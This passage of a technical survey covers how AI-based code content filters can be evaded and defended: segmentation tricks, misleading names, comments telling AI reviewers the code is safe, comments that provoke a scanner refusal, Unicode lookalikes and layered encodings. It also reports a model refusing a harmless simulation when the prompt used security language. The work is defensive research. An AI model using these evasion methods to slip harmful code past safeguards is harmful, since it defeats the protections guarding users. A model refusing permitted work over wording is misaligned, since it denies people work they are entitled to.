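A service can also block token-level access by accepting only text. However, Geh and colleagues note that some users need to send tokens, for example to fine-tune a model, and that the restriction cannot protect an open-weight model that people run themselves.

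Neither measure helps when the string itself has been changed. The tokeniser has already split `prnt` in the canonical way, so retokenising it gives the same three tokens. Some filters do use unusually short tokens as a hint that text is encoded.

For the third situation, companies can give the filter the same tokeniser as the model, so that both read the same tokens. A filter that uses the model's own activations has this match by design. The main practical benefit may be that less of a long program gets cut off. If a filter reads at most 512 tokens and its tokeniser produces 1.5 times as many tokens for code as the model's does, a program of 400 model tokens becomes 600 filter tokens, and the last 88 are cut off. This can happen with deeply indented code if the filter's tokeniser was built for prose and uses a token for every few spaces. Some older tokenisers also convert text to lower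 case or replace every character they don't recognise with the same "unknown" token, so the filter can't distinguish programs that differ only in those ways. A company can fix both problems without matching tokenisers by checking long programs in overlapping sections and choosing a tokeniser that preserves every byte.

Matching tokenisers also has a drawback, because a filter that shares the model's tokeniser, and perhaps its base model, is more likely to misread the same rare strings. Two filters with different tokenisers might catch each other's mistakes, but running both takes more compute.

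### Training on varied segmentations

Retokenising keeps unusual segmentations away from a model. The alternative is to include them in training, so that the model learns that `print` and `pr|int` mean the same thing. BPE-dropout, an older method, does this by randomly skipping merges while encoding the training text. If it skips the fourth merge in the example, `print` stays as `pr|int`. DeepSeek-V3's developers similarly split some tokens that contain several punctuation marks at random, but Zheng and colleagues note that the developers published no comparison showing how much this helped.

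*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons, starting with StochasTok. This method picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary and repeats this as often as the user wants. It cannot turn `revolution` into `re|vol|ution` if neither `revol` nor `volution` is in the vocabulary, because the first split would have to produce one of them. It also produces some segmentations more often than others. The paper's own method, Uniform-K, selects with equal probability from all segmentations at a given distance from the canonical one.

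They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then tested it on canonical tokens and on random segmentations:

| Segmentation during fine-tuning | Canonical test | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, 1 split per 10 tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Uniform-K, 1 split per 10 tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok, 5 splits per 10 tokens | 94.8% | 94.3% |
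| Uniform-K, 5 splits per 10 tokens | 96.2% | 95.6% |

With enough variety in training, the loss on random segmentations nearly disappeared, and accuracy on normal text did not fall. The trained model takes no longer to run. The choice of method made little difference at the higher rate.

The training method mattered more in the worst case. When Steger and colleagues searched for segmentations that would produce wrong answers, the accuracy of the model with canonical training fell from 94% to 6.1%, while that of the model trained with Uniform-K fell to 69.6%. A filter that does well on random segmentations may therefore still do badly on the worst one, so its builders should measure both.

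The team also derived a bound on how far a model's output can move. Let $k$ be the number of tokens in the new segmentation that were not in the old one. For a simplified model with a single layer, the expected worst change in the output is at most

$$\gamma = C\sqrt{k},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the model's weights. Four times as many new tokens can at most double the bound. The formula does not itself prove that varied training helps, because the training method appears only through the weights in $C$. The evidence for that part is a measurement: after varied training, the model's internal representations of different segmentations of the same token were closer together.

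Retraining isn't always possible, so the researchers also left a larger Llama model unchanged and put ten solved examples in its prompt. On the letter questions, accuracy with StochasTok's segmentations was 72.3% with examples in canonical tokens and 80.7% with examples in varied ones. The gains were mostly small on six general benchmarks.

Questions about letters probably exaggerate the problem, because they depend on spelling, which tokens hide. On the general benchmarks, the larger model lost about 2 to 7 percentage points when given random segmentations with canonical examples. All the tests were question answering, and none involved a content filter or harmful code. Still, the method takes little effort, and a team that already fine-tunes its own classifier has little reason not to try it. It is mainly a second line of defence where retokenising is available, but the main defence for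 open-weight models, where retokenising isn't available.

Geh and colleagues suspect that safety training is weak on unusual segmentations because it uses much less data than pretraining, and they would build safety into pretraining itself. Steger and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on varied segmentations, which takes less compute, could help considerably. After ordinary pretraining, it was enough for their small Llama model on questions about letters, but whether this carries over to refusals is untested.

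### Models that read bytes

A fixed vocabulary also produces under-trained tokens, which are so rare in the training data that the model learns almost nothing about them. This can happen when developers build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. Retokenising doesn't help, since an under-trained token can be part of the canonical tokenisation. Filter builders can count how often each token occurs in the classifier's training data and test the rarest ones separately. Rare variable names are less of a problem, since they usually split into several common tokens.

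Byte-level models avoid these problems by reading the bytes of the text directly instead of using a subword vocabulary, so `print` is always the five numbers 112, 114, 105, 110 and 116. There are only 256 possible bytes and only one way to segment any string.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they process longer sequences. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Broken Tokens?*, one token covered 3.7 bytes of code on average, so a byte-level model has to process nearly four times as many symbols for the same program. With roughly equal computing budgets, a byte-level model with 14 billion parameters solved 24.4% of the problems in one programming test, against 29.3% for a model that used tokens.

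To address this, the team trains the model mostly on compressed text and then runs it on bytes. During training, 90% of the samples are compressed, either into ordinary tokens or by a small neural network, and the other 10% are bytes. At 14 billion parameters, the version trained with tokens solved 30.5% of the same problems while reading only bytes. At half a billion parameters, it did worse than both alternatives, so a small, fast classifier might not benefit.

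To test robustness, the researchers changed programming problems in ways that preserved their meaning. They renamed functions, altered the formatting, rewrote the syntax and paraphrased the descriptions. For each kind of change they made five variants, and a model got credit only if it solved all five. For models with 7 billion parameters, the average results were:

| Model | Original problems | All five variants |
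|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Bytes, trained mostly on tokens | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| Bytes, trained mostly on neural compression | 30.5% | 19.8% |

The token model solved more of the original problems than the pure byte model but fewer of the altered ones. The test has only 164 problems, so the 3.8-point gap between the two models is about six problems. The models were writing code rather than judging it, so a filter might show a different pattern.

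Formatting accounts for the largest part of the difference. Changing only spaces and indentation slightly reduced the byte-level models' performance but made the token model much worse. This result fits the way tokenisers attach spaces to words. It also makes bytes attractive for a code filter, since reformatting is about the easiest change to make to a program. Rewriting the syntax, however, caused large losses for all four models.

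## Identifier names and comments

Programmers choose names and write comments mainly for other people. Python ignores comments, and a program runs the same whether a variable is called `total_price` or `f0`. But a classifier's input includes both names and comments, so innocuous ones might make a harmful program look harmless.

### Consistent renaming

Consistent renaming replaces an identifier with a new one everywhere it refers to the same thing. Here is a function that adds tax to a list of prices, first with its original names and then with placeholders:

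```python
def total_price(prices, tax):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax)

def f0(v0, v1):
    v2 = sum(v0)
    return v2 * (1 + v1)
```

For prices of 3 and 4 and a tax rate of 0.2, both versions return 8.4. The name `sum` has to stay because it is a built-in Python function.

Renaming preserves behaviour only if the new name is free and nothing else depends on the old one. Changing `subtotal` to `tax` would overwrite the tax rate, and the function would return 7 × (1 + 7), or 56. Programs can also look up a name while they run:

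```python
def double(n):
    return n * 2

globals()["double"](4)  # 8
```

If a program looks up a function by the string `"double"`, a tool that renames only identifiers will change the function's name but not the string, and the lookup will fail. Renaming can also break another program that calls `total_price` by name, or change the column headings in files when a program takes them from its variable names. A filter can avoid these problems by renaming identifiers in a copy that it reads but never runs, but that copy may no longer show that `"double"` refers to the function.

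Renaming an identifier also changes its tokens. The small tokeniser from the previous section encodes `print` as one token but splits the made-up name `nitrip` into six, so replacing `print` with `nitrip` ten times adds 50 tokens to a program. As with the mistyped `prnt`, retokenising doesn't help, because the classifier still receives an unfamiliar string in place of a familiar word.

### The Face/Off experiments

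Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models depend on identifier names. Their framework, Face/Off, presents the same code with its original names, with similar words, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, or with misleading names from another program chosen at random. They renamed only identifiers defined within the code, excluded cases of dynamic lookup and external interaction, and checked that the program's structure stayed the same.

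In one task, a model decided whether a description fitted a piece of code. The table shows how often each model accepted the correct description.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9% | 83.7% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 81.0% | 73.2% | 70.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5% | 69.3% | 59.5% | 39.2% |

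The models still rejected nearly all unrelated descriptions, except that Llama's rejection rate fell to 82% with misleading names. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo with placeholders is uncertain because the paper gives a figure of 42.9% elsewhere.

The other tasks were searching for code from a description, summarising code in a sentence and completing a half-written function. Misleading names produced the lowest score for every model in every task. In code search, where 100 means the right program always came first, a small model called CodeBERT fell from 93.1 to 37.1. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same design but also receives information about how data moves between variables, fell to 45.8. In code completion, misleading names cut the success rate by 17% to 34%. Placeholders did little damage in that task, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them.

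Lower scores alone could mean that strange names confuse the models. To test whether the names pull the answer in a particular direction, Shen and colleagues asked the models to choose between the correct description and the description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with the original names, 99.0% with placeholders and 76.1% with misleading names. On this easier task, Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, but much worse with misleading names.

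In one example, a function that computed how far numbers lie from their average was given names such as `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo then completed it by counting even and odd numbers, although the existing line still computed an average.

#### Attempts to remove the effect

Shen and colleagues tried warning the larger models that someone might have altered the names. They told the models to replace all names with neutral ones before answering, and also gave them solved examples with altered names. Some scores improved, but a gap between original and misleading names always remained.

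The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on code with placeholder names. Without this training, CodeT5's summaries scored 22.6 for word overlap with a human summary when the code had its original names, and 11.7 when the names were misleading. After training only on placeholder code, the scores were 20.9 and 15.0, so the gap shrank by nearly half but the score for original names fell. Training on an equal mix of original and placeholder code preserved the score for original names but raised the score for misleading names only to 12.3. The researchers did not train on misleading names, so fine-tuning might achieve more than this.

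Names are often useful evidence in these tasks, so some loss of accuracy is expected when they are removed. A control experiment asked what type of value a variable holds, in cases where the surrounding code already gave the answer. For each of 317 variables, the researchers changed only the variable's own name. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Names apparently matter less when nearby code provides the answer, although most of these variables held simple types such as numbers and text.

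The larger models in Face/Off date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this purpose.

### Tests on later models

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) included somewhat newer models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o correctly summarised a Minesweeper program with its original names. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Across a set of similar everyday programs, GPT-4o's summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. On competition problems, where half the variable names have about two letters or fewer, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

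Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which in principle doesn't depend on names. On the competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 56.4% when the new names were hard to tell apart, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 99.3% to 91.8%. Some of the original accuracy probably came from memorised outputs. When the researchers changed the inputs but kept the original names, GPT-4o gave the old, now incorrect output for 13 competition problems. It did so for five problems with hard-to-distinguish names and two with misleading names.

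*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two harmless programs, a physics simulation and a route finder. In readable code, the model corrected names that contradicted the calculation, such as `attraction` for a repelling force. But when it had to restore obfuscated code, it kept the wrong names, even in all nine runs where the prompt told it to verify them. In most runs with the physics program, its comments described the operation correctly beside a variable with the wrong name. The model therefore seems to have identified the calculation correctly without using that information to choose the name. The study covers only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo scored the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong.

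Alarming names did not mislead the model much. It recognised that a function whose name suggested password theft only calculated a distance. The wording of the request mattered more. In five runs with each prompt, the model never refused the simulation when the prompt was ordinary but always refused it when the prompt used security language. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examines newer reasoning models and treats confident errors about code with misleading names as a failure that people share.

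#### Reading a variable's role from activations

A filter that reads a model's activations might depend less on identifier names than the model's written answers do. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations contain a variable's role, such as adding up values, stepping through a list or keeping the best result so far. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

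The probes scored a variable with the role higher than one without it about 91% of the time. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered this rate by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, though the other names and comments stayed in place.

The probes were better at comparing two versions of a program than at judging one version against a fixed threshold. Editing the code so that a variable lost its role usually lowered the probes' score, but 68% to 71% of the edited versions still scored above the threshold. A filter would face the same difficulty, because it has to pass or block each program without another version for comparison. The probes compared original and edited code little better than chance when applied at the variable itself, but did much better at the end of the statement, because by then the model had read what happened to the variable.

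### From summaries to judgements of harm

None of these studies tested a content filter, but there is some reason to expect the same weakness. To distinguish a backup tool from ransomware, a filter must infer the program's purpose, much as a summariser does. Both programs might encrypt a folder, and a name like `backup_key` could change how the filter classifies the code.

A filter, however, doesn't need a good summary. A few operations may be enough to detect harm, as the nearby code was enough in the type experiment, and consistent renaming cannot hide calls to outside libraries. A model that writes vaguer summaries after renaming might therefore detect harm just as well. Filter builders can test this by renaming the identifiers in their own test set and comparing recall and the false positive rate before and after. The section on program behaviour covers comparable tests on malware detectors.

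### Comments

Comments never run, so adding or removing them doesn't change what the program does. Python's docstrings, the quoted descriptions at the start of a function, are a partial exception because a program can read them.

In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for other companies, found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which the company inserted between 1 and 1,000 similar notices into 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive. It then asked seven language models to judge the results, in 18,400 calls. Testing 100 scripts in 23 versions would take eight models to reach that total, so the published tables may omit one.

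Adding 20 of the notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but raised another's from 65% to 75%. With 1,000 notices, the second model detected 91%, apparently because it treated so much repetition as suspicious. The three most capable models detected at least as many as without the notices in both cases.

File size had a much larger effect:

| File size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
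|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

For files over 3 MB, detection fell to between 12% and 18%. The models could process at most 376 KB to 2.8 MB at once, so none could process a whole file of that size. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious lines within their limit when large amounts of ordinary library code surrounded those lines. The company recommends separating a script's own code from such libraries before the model processes it. File signatures would work for this where the script contains unaltered copies of published libraries.

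Cloudflare also reports that notices reduced detection most when they made up less than 1% of a file, where average detection was 53.3%, against 67.3% without notices. File size probably explains most of this. Twenty short comments are a tiny share of a 3 MB file but a large share of a small one, so the under-1% group contains disproportionately many of the big files that models miss anyway. Weighting the rows of the table by number of scripts gives average detection of 66.8% with no notices, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with twenty.

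The test set contained no harmless scripts, so these figures measure only recall. Detection approached 99% when notices made up more than a quarter of the file, but a model that flagged every heavily commented file would do just as well. With 1,000 notices, one model flagged 68% of the scripts when the notices were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. If the model reacts to the language itself, harmless code with Russian comments could trigger false alarms, which Cloudflare did not measure.

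#### Safety claims in code review

Studies of code review, where a model looks for accidental flaws instead of malicious intent, also find that false comments usually have little effect. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) gave eight models 100 flawed programs with various comments, including false claims that a security team had approved the code. The changes in detection ranged from −5% to +4%, and none was statistically significant. He wrote the comments once and did not adapt them to each model, so a persistent attacker might do better.

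*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, dismisses a suspected flaw only if it finds a reason in the code itself, so a comment saying that the code is safe is not enough. Another tool, RepoAudit, dropped a real flaw in one of three runs after the researchers planted such a comment. Some scanners also skip any line or file marked with a special comment, so no model judges that code. These markers are convenient for a company checking its own programs, but a filter for untrusted code should ignore them.

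#### Comments that provoke a refusal

Attackers can also use a comment to try to stop the analysis altogether. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment with a request on a dangerous subject unrelated to the code. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious part. ESET does not report whether the comment worked against any scanner.

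A filter should treat a model's refusal as a missing verdict, hold the file back and send it to another check. It should do the same with unreadable answers, which some of the models in Cloudflare's experiment returned when a script contained 1,000 or more notices. A filter that blocks a file only when the answer contains the word "malicious" would let the file through in both cases. ESET's Juraj Janosik, in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, similarly recommends backing AI analysis with other methods, such as running the file in isolation.

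### Stripping names and comments

The obvious remedy is to delete comments and give variables neutral names, since neither change affects what the program does. Cloudflare recommends doing both before a model reads the code, but reports no test of either step.

For names, this is a form of canonicalisation. Let $A(p)$ be program $p$ with its local names replaced by `v0`, `v1` and so on, in order of appearance. If $q$ is a consistent renaming of $p$, the two become identical:

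$$A(p) = A(q), \quad \text{so} \quad F(A(p)) = F(A(q)).$$

The filter $F$ must then give both the same verdict, provided that it always gives the same text the same verdict. Fine-tuning cannot guarantee that the two verdicts match. The guarantee covers only renaming, and reordering two lines can change $A(p)$.

Replacing identifiers with placeholders also removes honest names. In the Face/Off matching task, placeholders would lower GPT-4o mini's acceptance of correct descriptions from 76.5% to 59.5% for programs with honest names and raise it from 39.2% to 59.5% for programs with misleading ones. They would improve the average only if more than about 46% of programs had misleading names (45% for Llama and 31% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2). Ordinary users rarely choose misleading names, so placeholders would probably lower average accuracy, but a filter also has to withstand the few people who choose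 names to evade it.

Removing comments can also reduce detection. Thornton found this in the weaker models, which had apparently relied on helpful comments. Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, tested models on programs that move assets between blockchains. The models correctly identified 24% of the flaws without comments and 60% with the original comments. Some of those comments described the flaw, so the test overstates how much comments normally help. Of the four defences Thornton tried, giving the model the results of a conventional code scanner worked best, raising detection to 96.9%. He had included only flaws that such scanners can find, which favours that defence.

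Another reason for a content filter to keep comments is that the user receives them. A model could put harmful instructions in a comment, or comment out a whole program that would run once someone deleted the `#` signs. A filter that discarded comments before checking the answer would miss both.

Builders can check both the original code and a copy stripped of comments and meaningful names, and block the answer if either looks harmful. A reassuring name or comment then cannot prevent the filter from blocking code that looks harmful without it. *SPLASH* (2026), a method for finding flaws in generated code, blanks out comments but keeps every line break, so the line numbers in its warnings still match the original.

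Using two checks can also produce more false alarms, at most the sum of what each produces alone. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate could reach 1%. In the earlier example with 1 harmful request in 10,000, precision would fall from about 2% to 1% if recall stayed the same. None of these studies tested the combination on a content filter, so its actual false positive rate is unknown.

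## Encodings, and decoding before filtering

Renaming obscures a program's purpose but leaves its operations readable. An encoding can hide the operations too, because the filter may receive only a coded form of the text that the computer eventually runs. The word "encoding" can mean three things.

A character encoding determines which bytes represent each character. In UTF-8, the usual choice today, `é` takes two bytes (C3 and A9 in base 16), while in the older Latin-1 it takes one (E9). UTF-16 uses at least two bytes for every character, so `cat` becomes 63 00 61 00 74 00, and a search for the bytes 63 61 74 finds nothing. A filter has to decode a file with the same encoding the programming language will use. Python assumes UTF-8 unless a comment in the first two lines names another encoding, so a filter that deletes comments should read that comment before deleting it.

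Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows several spellings of what looks like the same name. The letter `é` can be a single character or a plain `e` followed by a separate accent. The Latin `i` and the Cyrillic `і` look alike but are different letters.

Finally, a program can store text in a coded form, such as Base64, and decode it while running.

### Standard form before checking

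Long before code models existed, security engineers had a rule to convert input to its standard form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses since 2006, describes programs that check the input before converting it. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if the path begins with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes that check, but two dots mean the parent folder, so the path's standard form is `/`, which is outside the permitted folder.

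MITRE also lists a real product that searched web addresses for `<` and other special characters. Web addresses can represent any character as a percent sign and two base-16 digits. The product decoded these only after its search, so it missed `%3E`, which stands for `>`. A filter that searches a program for forbidden words without first decoding the program's Base64 strings has the same flaw.

The entry adds a warning against decoding the same input twice. For example, `%2541` decodes to `%41`, which decodes to `A`. If a filter decodes once and the application decodes twice, the application gets text that the filter never checked. A content filter often can't control what happens to the text later, but it can keep a copy from each stage of decoding and check them all.

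### Names in Unicode

Python converts identifiers to a standard form called NFKC as it reads a program. NFKC joins a letter and its accent into one character and replaces many variants, such as bold mathematical letters, with ordinary ones. It does not apply to strings:

```python
def double(n):
    return n * 2

𝐝𝐨𝐮𝐛𝐥𝐞(4)               # 8
globals()["𝐝𝐨𝐮𝐛𝐥𝐞"](4)  # KeyError
```

The first call works because Python converts the bold name to `double`. The second fails because the bold name is inside a string, which Python doesn't convert. A filter that compares characters treats the two spellings as unrelated, so it should apply NFKC to the names in a Python program before checking them.

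Other languages follow different rules. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), a Unicode Consortium standard, recommends the milder NFC for languages that distinguish capitals from small letters, and NFKC for those that ignore the difference. NFC joins letters and accents but leaves bold letters alone, so names count as the same only if they look the same. Python uses NFKC even though it distinguishes capitals.

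Choosing the wrong normalisation form can change what a program does. In one example, a program that prints documents has two counters whose names differ only in how `é` is spelled. It counts correctly in a language that doesn't normalise names, but in a language that treats the two spellings as one name, it reports 0 lines in total and double the right number for each document. As with renaming, a filter should therefore normalise only a copy of the code.

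Neither form merges lookalike letters from different alphabets. Leroy and Davis give a C program that seems to set every number in a table to zero but clears only a diagonal, because one loop counter is a Cyrillic `і` and the other a Latin `i`. To find such pairs, Unicode defines a "skeleton", a simplified form that is identical for names that look alike. A filter could compare skeletons to catch a listed word in which one letter has been swapped for a lookalike. But skeletons are suitable only for comparison, because replacing the names in the C program with their skeletons would merge its two counters.

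The standard splits names at capitals and underscores, then warns about a part with mixed alphabets only if that part could pass for a word in one alphabet. Flagging every letter that resembles an English one would cause too many false alarms for people who program in Russian or Greek. Flagging every name that mixes alphabets would also cause false alarms, since a Russian programmer might reasonably call something `HTTPЗапрос` ("HTTP request"). The standard's check still misses a name such as `ехр`, which is written entirely in Cyrillic but looks like the standard function `exp`. Catching it requires comparing the name with the others that the program can use.

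The comment-stripping described in the previous section depends on where lines end, and programming languages recognise different Unicode line-break characters. In C, a comment continues past U+2028, even though an editor may display a new line there. In Ada 2005, U+0085 ends a comment, although some editors don't show the break. A filter that ends comments in the wrong place may discard code that runs, or treat part of a comment as code.

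Unicode can also make code display in a different order from how it is stored. In a Rust example from the standard, a left shift looks like a right shift. This misleads human reviewers more than filters, which read characters in their stored order.

### The decoding loop

To check text that a program decodes as it runs, a filter has to decode the text itself. It normalises the text and decodes any pieces that seem encoded. It then repeats these steps on each result, up to a fixed depth, and checks the text at every layer.

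This program prints "hello" after decoding it from Base64 twice:

```python
from base64 import b64decode
greeting = "YUdWc2JHOD0="
print(b64decode(b64decode(greeting)).decode())
```

The following function collects the layers. It handles only Base64, while a working filter would have a decoder for each common scheme.

```python
import re
from base64 import b64decode
from unicodedata import normalize

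def layers(text, depth):
    text = normalize("NFKC", text)
    found = [text]
    if depth == 0:
        return found
    for piece in re.findall(r"[A-Za-z0-9+/]{6,}={0,2}", text):
        try:
            inner = b64decode(piece, validate=True).decode("utf-8")
        except ValueError:
            continue  # not Base64, or not readable text
        found += layers(inner, depth - 1)
    return found
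```

With a depth of 2, it returns three texts:

| Layer | Text | Contains "hello"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the program itself | no |
| 1 | `aGVsbG8=` | no |
| 2 | `hello` | yes |

With a depth of 1, the function would stop at `aGVsbG8=`, and a search for "hello" would fail. If the last layer still looks encoded, the filter should record that it stopped early and not treat the text as clean.

The variable name `greeting` also looks like Base64, since it consists of eight permitted characters. Decoding it produces bytes that are not valid UTF-8, so the function discards the result. Checking for valid UTF-8 isn't always enough. If the program had stored `cat` in UTF-16, its bytes would also be valid UTF-8, but the decoded text would have an invisible null character after each letter, and a search for "cat" would miss it. The filter must therefore determine the character encoding again after each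 decoding.

The filter checks every layer of encoding because each can contain different evidence. The innermost text may be a harmless-looking command, while the outer program shows what the command acts on. It therefore also helps to put the decoded text back in its place in the program and check the combined version.

Base64 turns four characters into three bytes, so each layer is at most three quarters as long as the one before. Starting from $n$ characters, the total length of all layers is less than

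$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \cdots\right) = 4n.$$

Data compressed with the method used in ordinary zip files can expand about a thousandfold when decompressed, so the filter also needs a cap on the size of what it unpacks.

### Scanning before and after decoding

The best measurements of decoding before scanning come from malware detection for PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language for administering Windows. *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool based on the observation that an obfuscated script contains instructions for its own decoding, because it must restore its original text before running it.

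The tool parses a script into a syntax tree, which shows how small expressions combine into larger ones. A classifier picks out the parts that look obfuscated, using 76 features such as the mix of characters and the depth of the tree. The tool runs each suspicious part in isolation, starting with the smallest. If the result is a string, as when `"hel" + "lo"` gives `"hello"`, the tool replaces the part with that string and parses the script again. Otherwise it tries a larger part. It repeats this until nothing looks obfuscated.

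The researchers disguised each of 75 malicious scripts in four ways and submitted them to Microsoft Defender and to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products. They counted a script as detected by VirusTotal if any product flagged it.

| Form of the script | Defender | Defender after decoding | VirusTotal | VirusTotal after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
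| Individual words split or reordered | 0.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Whole script split or reordered | 1.3% | 78.6% | 8.0% | 90.6% |
| Encrypted, with the key in the script | 0.0% | 84.0% | 2.6% | 96.0% |
| Base-16 digits | 0.0% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% |

Obfuscation nearly eliminated detection, and decoding restored most of it. Detection recovered least when the obfuscation affected individual words, because the decoded script then differed more from the original. Decoding took less than half a second on average for scripts averaging 5.4 kilobytes.

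Neither scanner flagged any of the 75 harmless scripts, obfuscated or not. With so few scripts, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would be far too high for a filter on ordinary requests. The test also provides little evidence about nested encodings, because most samples had only one layer. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers turned off the step that puts decoded text back into the tree.

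Li, Chen and colleagues excluded three antivirus products from these figures because those products flagged obfuscation itself, even in harmless scripts. Companies also obfuscate code for legitimate reasons, such as protecting their intellectual property.

Decoding did not make the scanners robust to other changes. When the researchers mixed lines of harmless code into the decoded scripts, detection by two earlier research classifiers fell from 95.7% to 34.7% for the one based on characters and from 90.7% to 9.6% for the one based on syntax trees. The researchers' own detector, which looked for telling combinations of commands, still detected 92.3%.

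#### Microsoft's scanning interface

A scanner that imitates a script's decoding may have to keep adding new decoding steps. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* gives the example of a script that writes a message on the screen. A scanner can search for the message until the script's author splits it into two strings. If the scanner learns to join strings, the author can switch to Base64, and then to a calculation on each character. Scanners then start looking for the obfuscation itself, which causes false alarms when it resembles ordinary code.

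AMSI avoids much of this problem by scanning code just before it runs. PowerShell passes the code to the installed security software, which can allow or block it. A script that decodes another script has to hand over the plain version before running it, so the scanner doesn't need to know the encoding. *Defensive Technology* (2024) lists other Windows components that submit code for scanning, and notes that any program can send text to AMSI and any security product can receive it.

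However, PowerShell passes the interface the code it is about to run, but not the value of every expression in that code. *PowerPeeler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a script joins two strings and uses the result as data, the scanner still receives the strings separately. In the greeting example, it would receive `"hel" + "lo"` and never `"hello"`.

AMSI is also of limited use for a code model. It works only on the machine where the code runs, and Microsoft says it doesn't currently support Python or Perl. The text it captures can still help build filters. *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* describes classifiers trained and tested on real scripts collected this way.

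#### Decoding by running the script

Tools that decode without running the whole program struggle when the decoding depends on variables and loops. This harmless program stores a greeting as numbers, each one higher than the code for its letter:

```python
codes = [105, 102, 109, 109, 112]
word = ""
for c in codes:
    word += chr(c - 1)
print(word)  # hello
```

A Base64 decoder finds nothing here, and running a single line doesn't help, because the value of `word` depends on the whole loop. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore modified PowerShell. Their tool, PowerPeeler, runs the entire script, records the result of each expression and writes it back into the text.

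PowerPeeler was tested on 4,264 obfuscated script files and 381 obfuscated commands, selected from more than 1.7 million malicious samples. It decoded 95% correctly, against 46% for the next-best tool. In over 97% of cases, the decoded script made the same important system calls as the original. Running PowerPeeler before or after a tool that doesn't run the whole script recovered at least 12% more web addresses and similar data.

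GPT-4 did well on simple scripts but was unreliable on long or complex ones, because it had to infer values that PowerPeeler could observe. Current models are much stronger, so the test needs to be repeated with them. An agent that can run code could also calculate the values instead of inferring them.

Automated decoding still leaves some work for people. Researchers used PowerDecode, one of the older tools that PowerPeeler outperformed, on a dataset described in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026). A detector still flagged 11% of the collection as obfuscated, and the researchers cleaned up the remaining scripts by hand. Manual cleanup isn't possible for a filter that has to run while a user waits.

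### Counting characters per token

Before decoding anything, a filter has to notice that text is encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a very cheap test for requests to language models. A tokeniser has long tokens for common words but not for the jumble that an encoding produces, so it splits encoded text into shorter pieces. The test measures the average length:

$$\text{CPT} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

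In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 GPT-4o tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A text counts as encoded if its ratio of characters to tokens is below the threshold for its tokeniser.

The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, using Base64, binary digits, the Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For each tokeniser, they chose the threshold that best separated the originals from the encoded versions.

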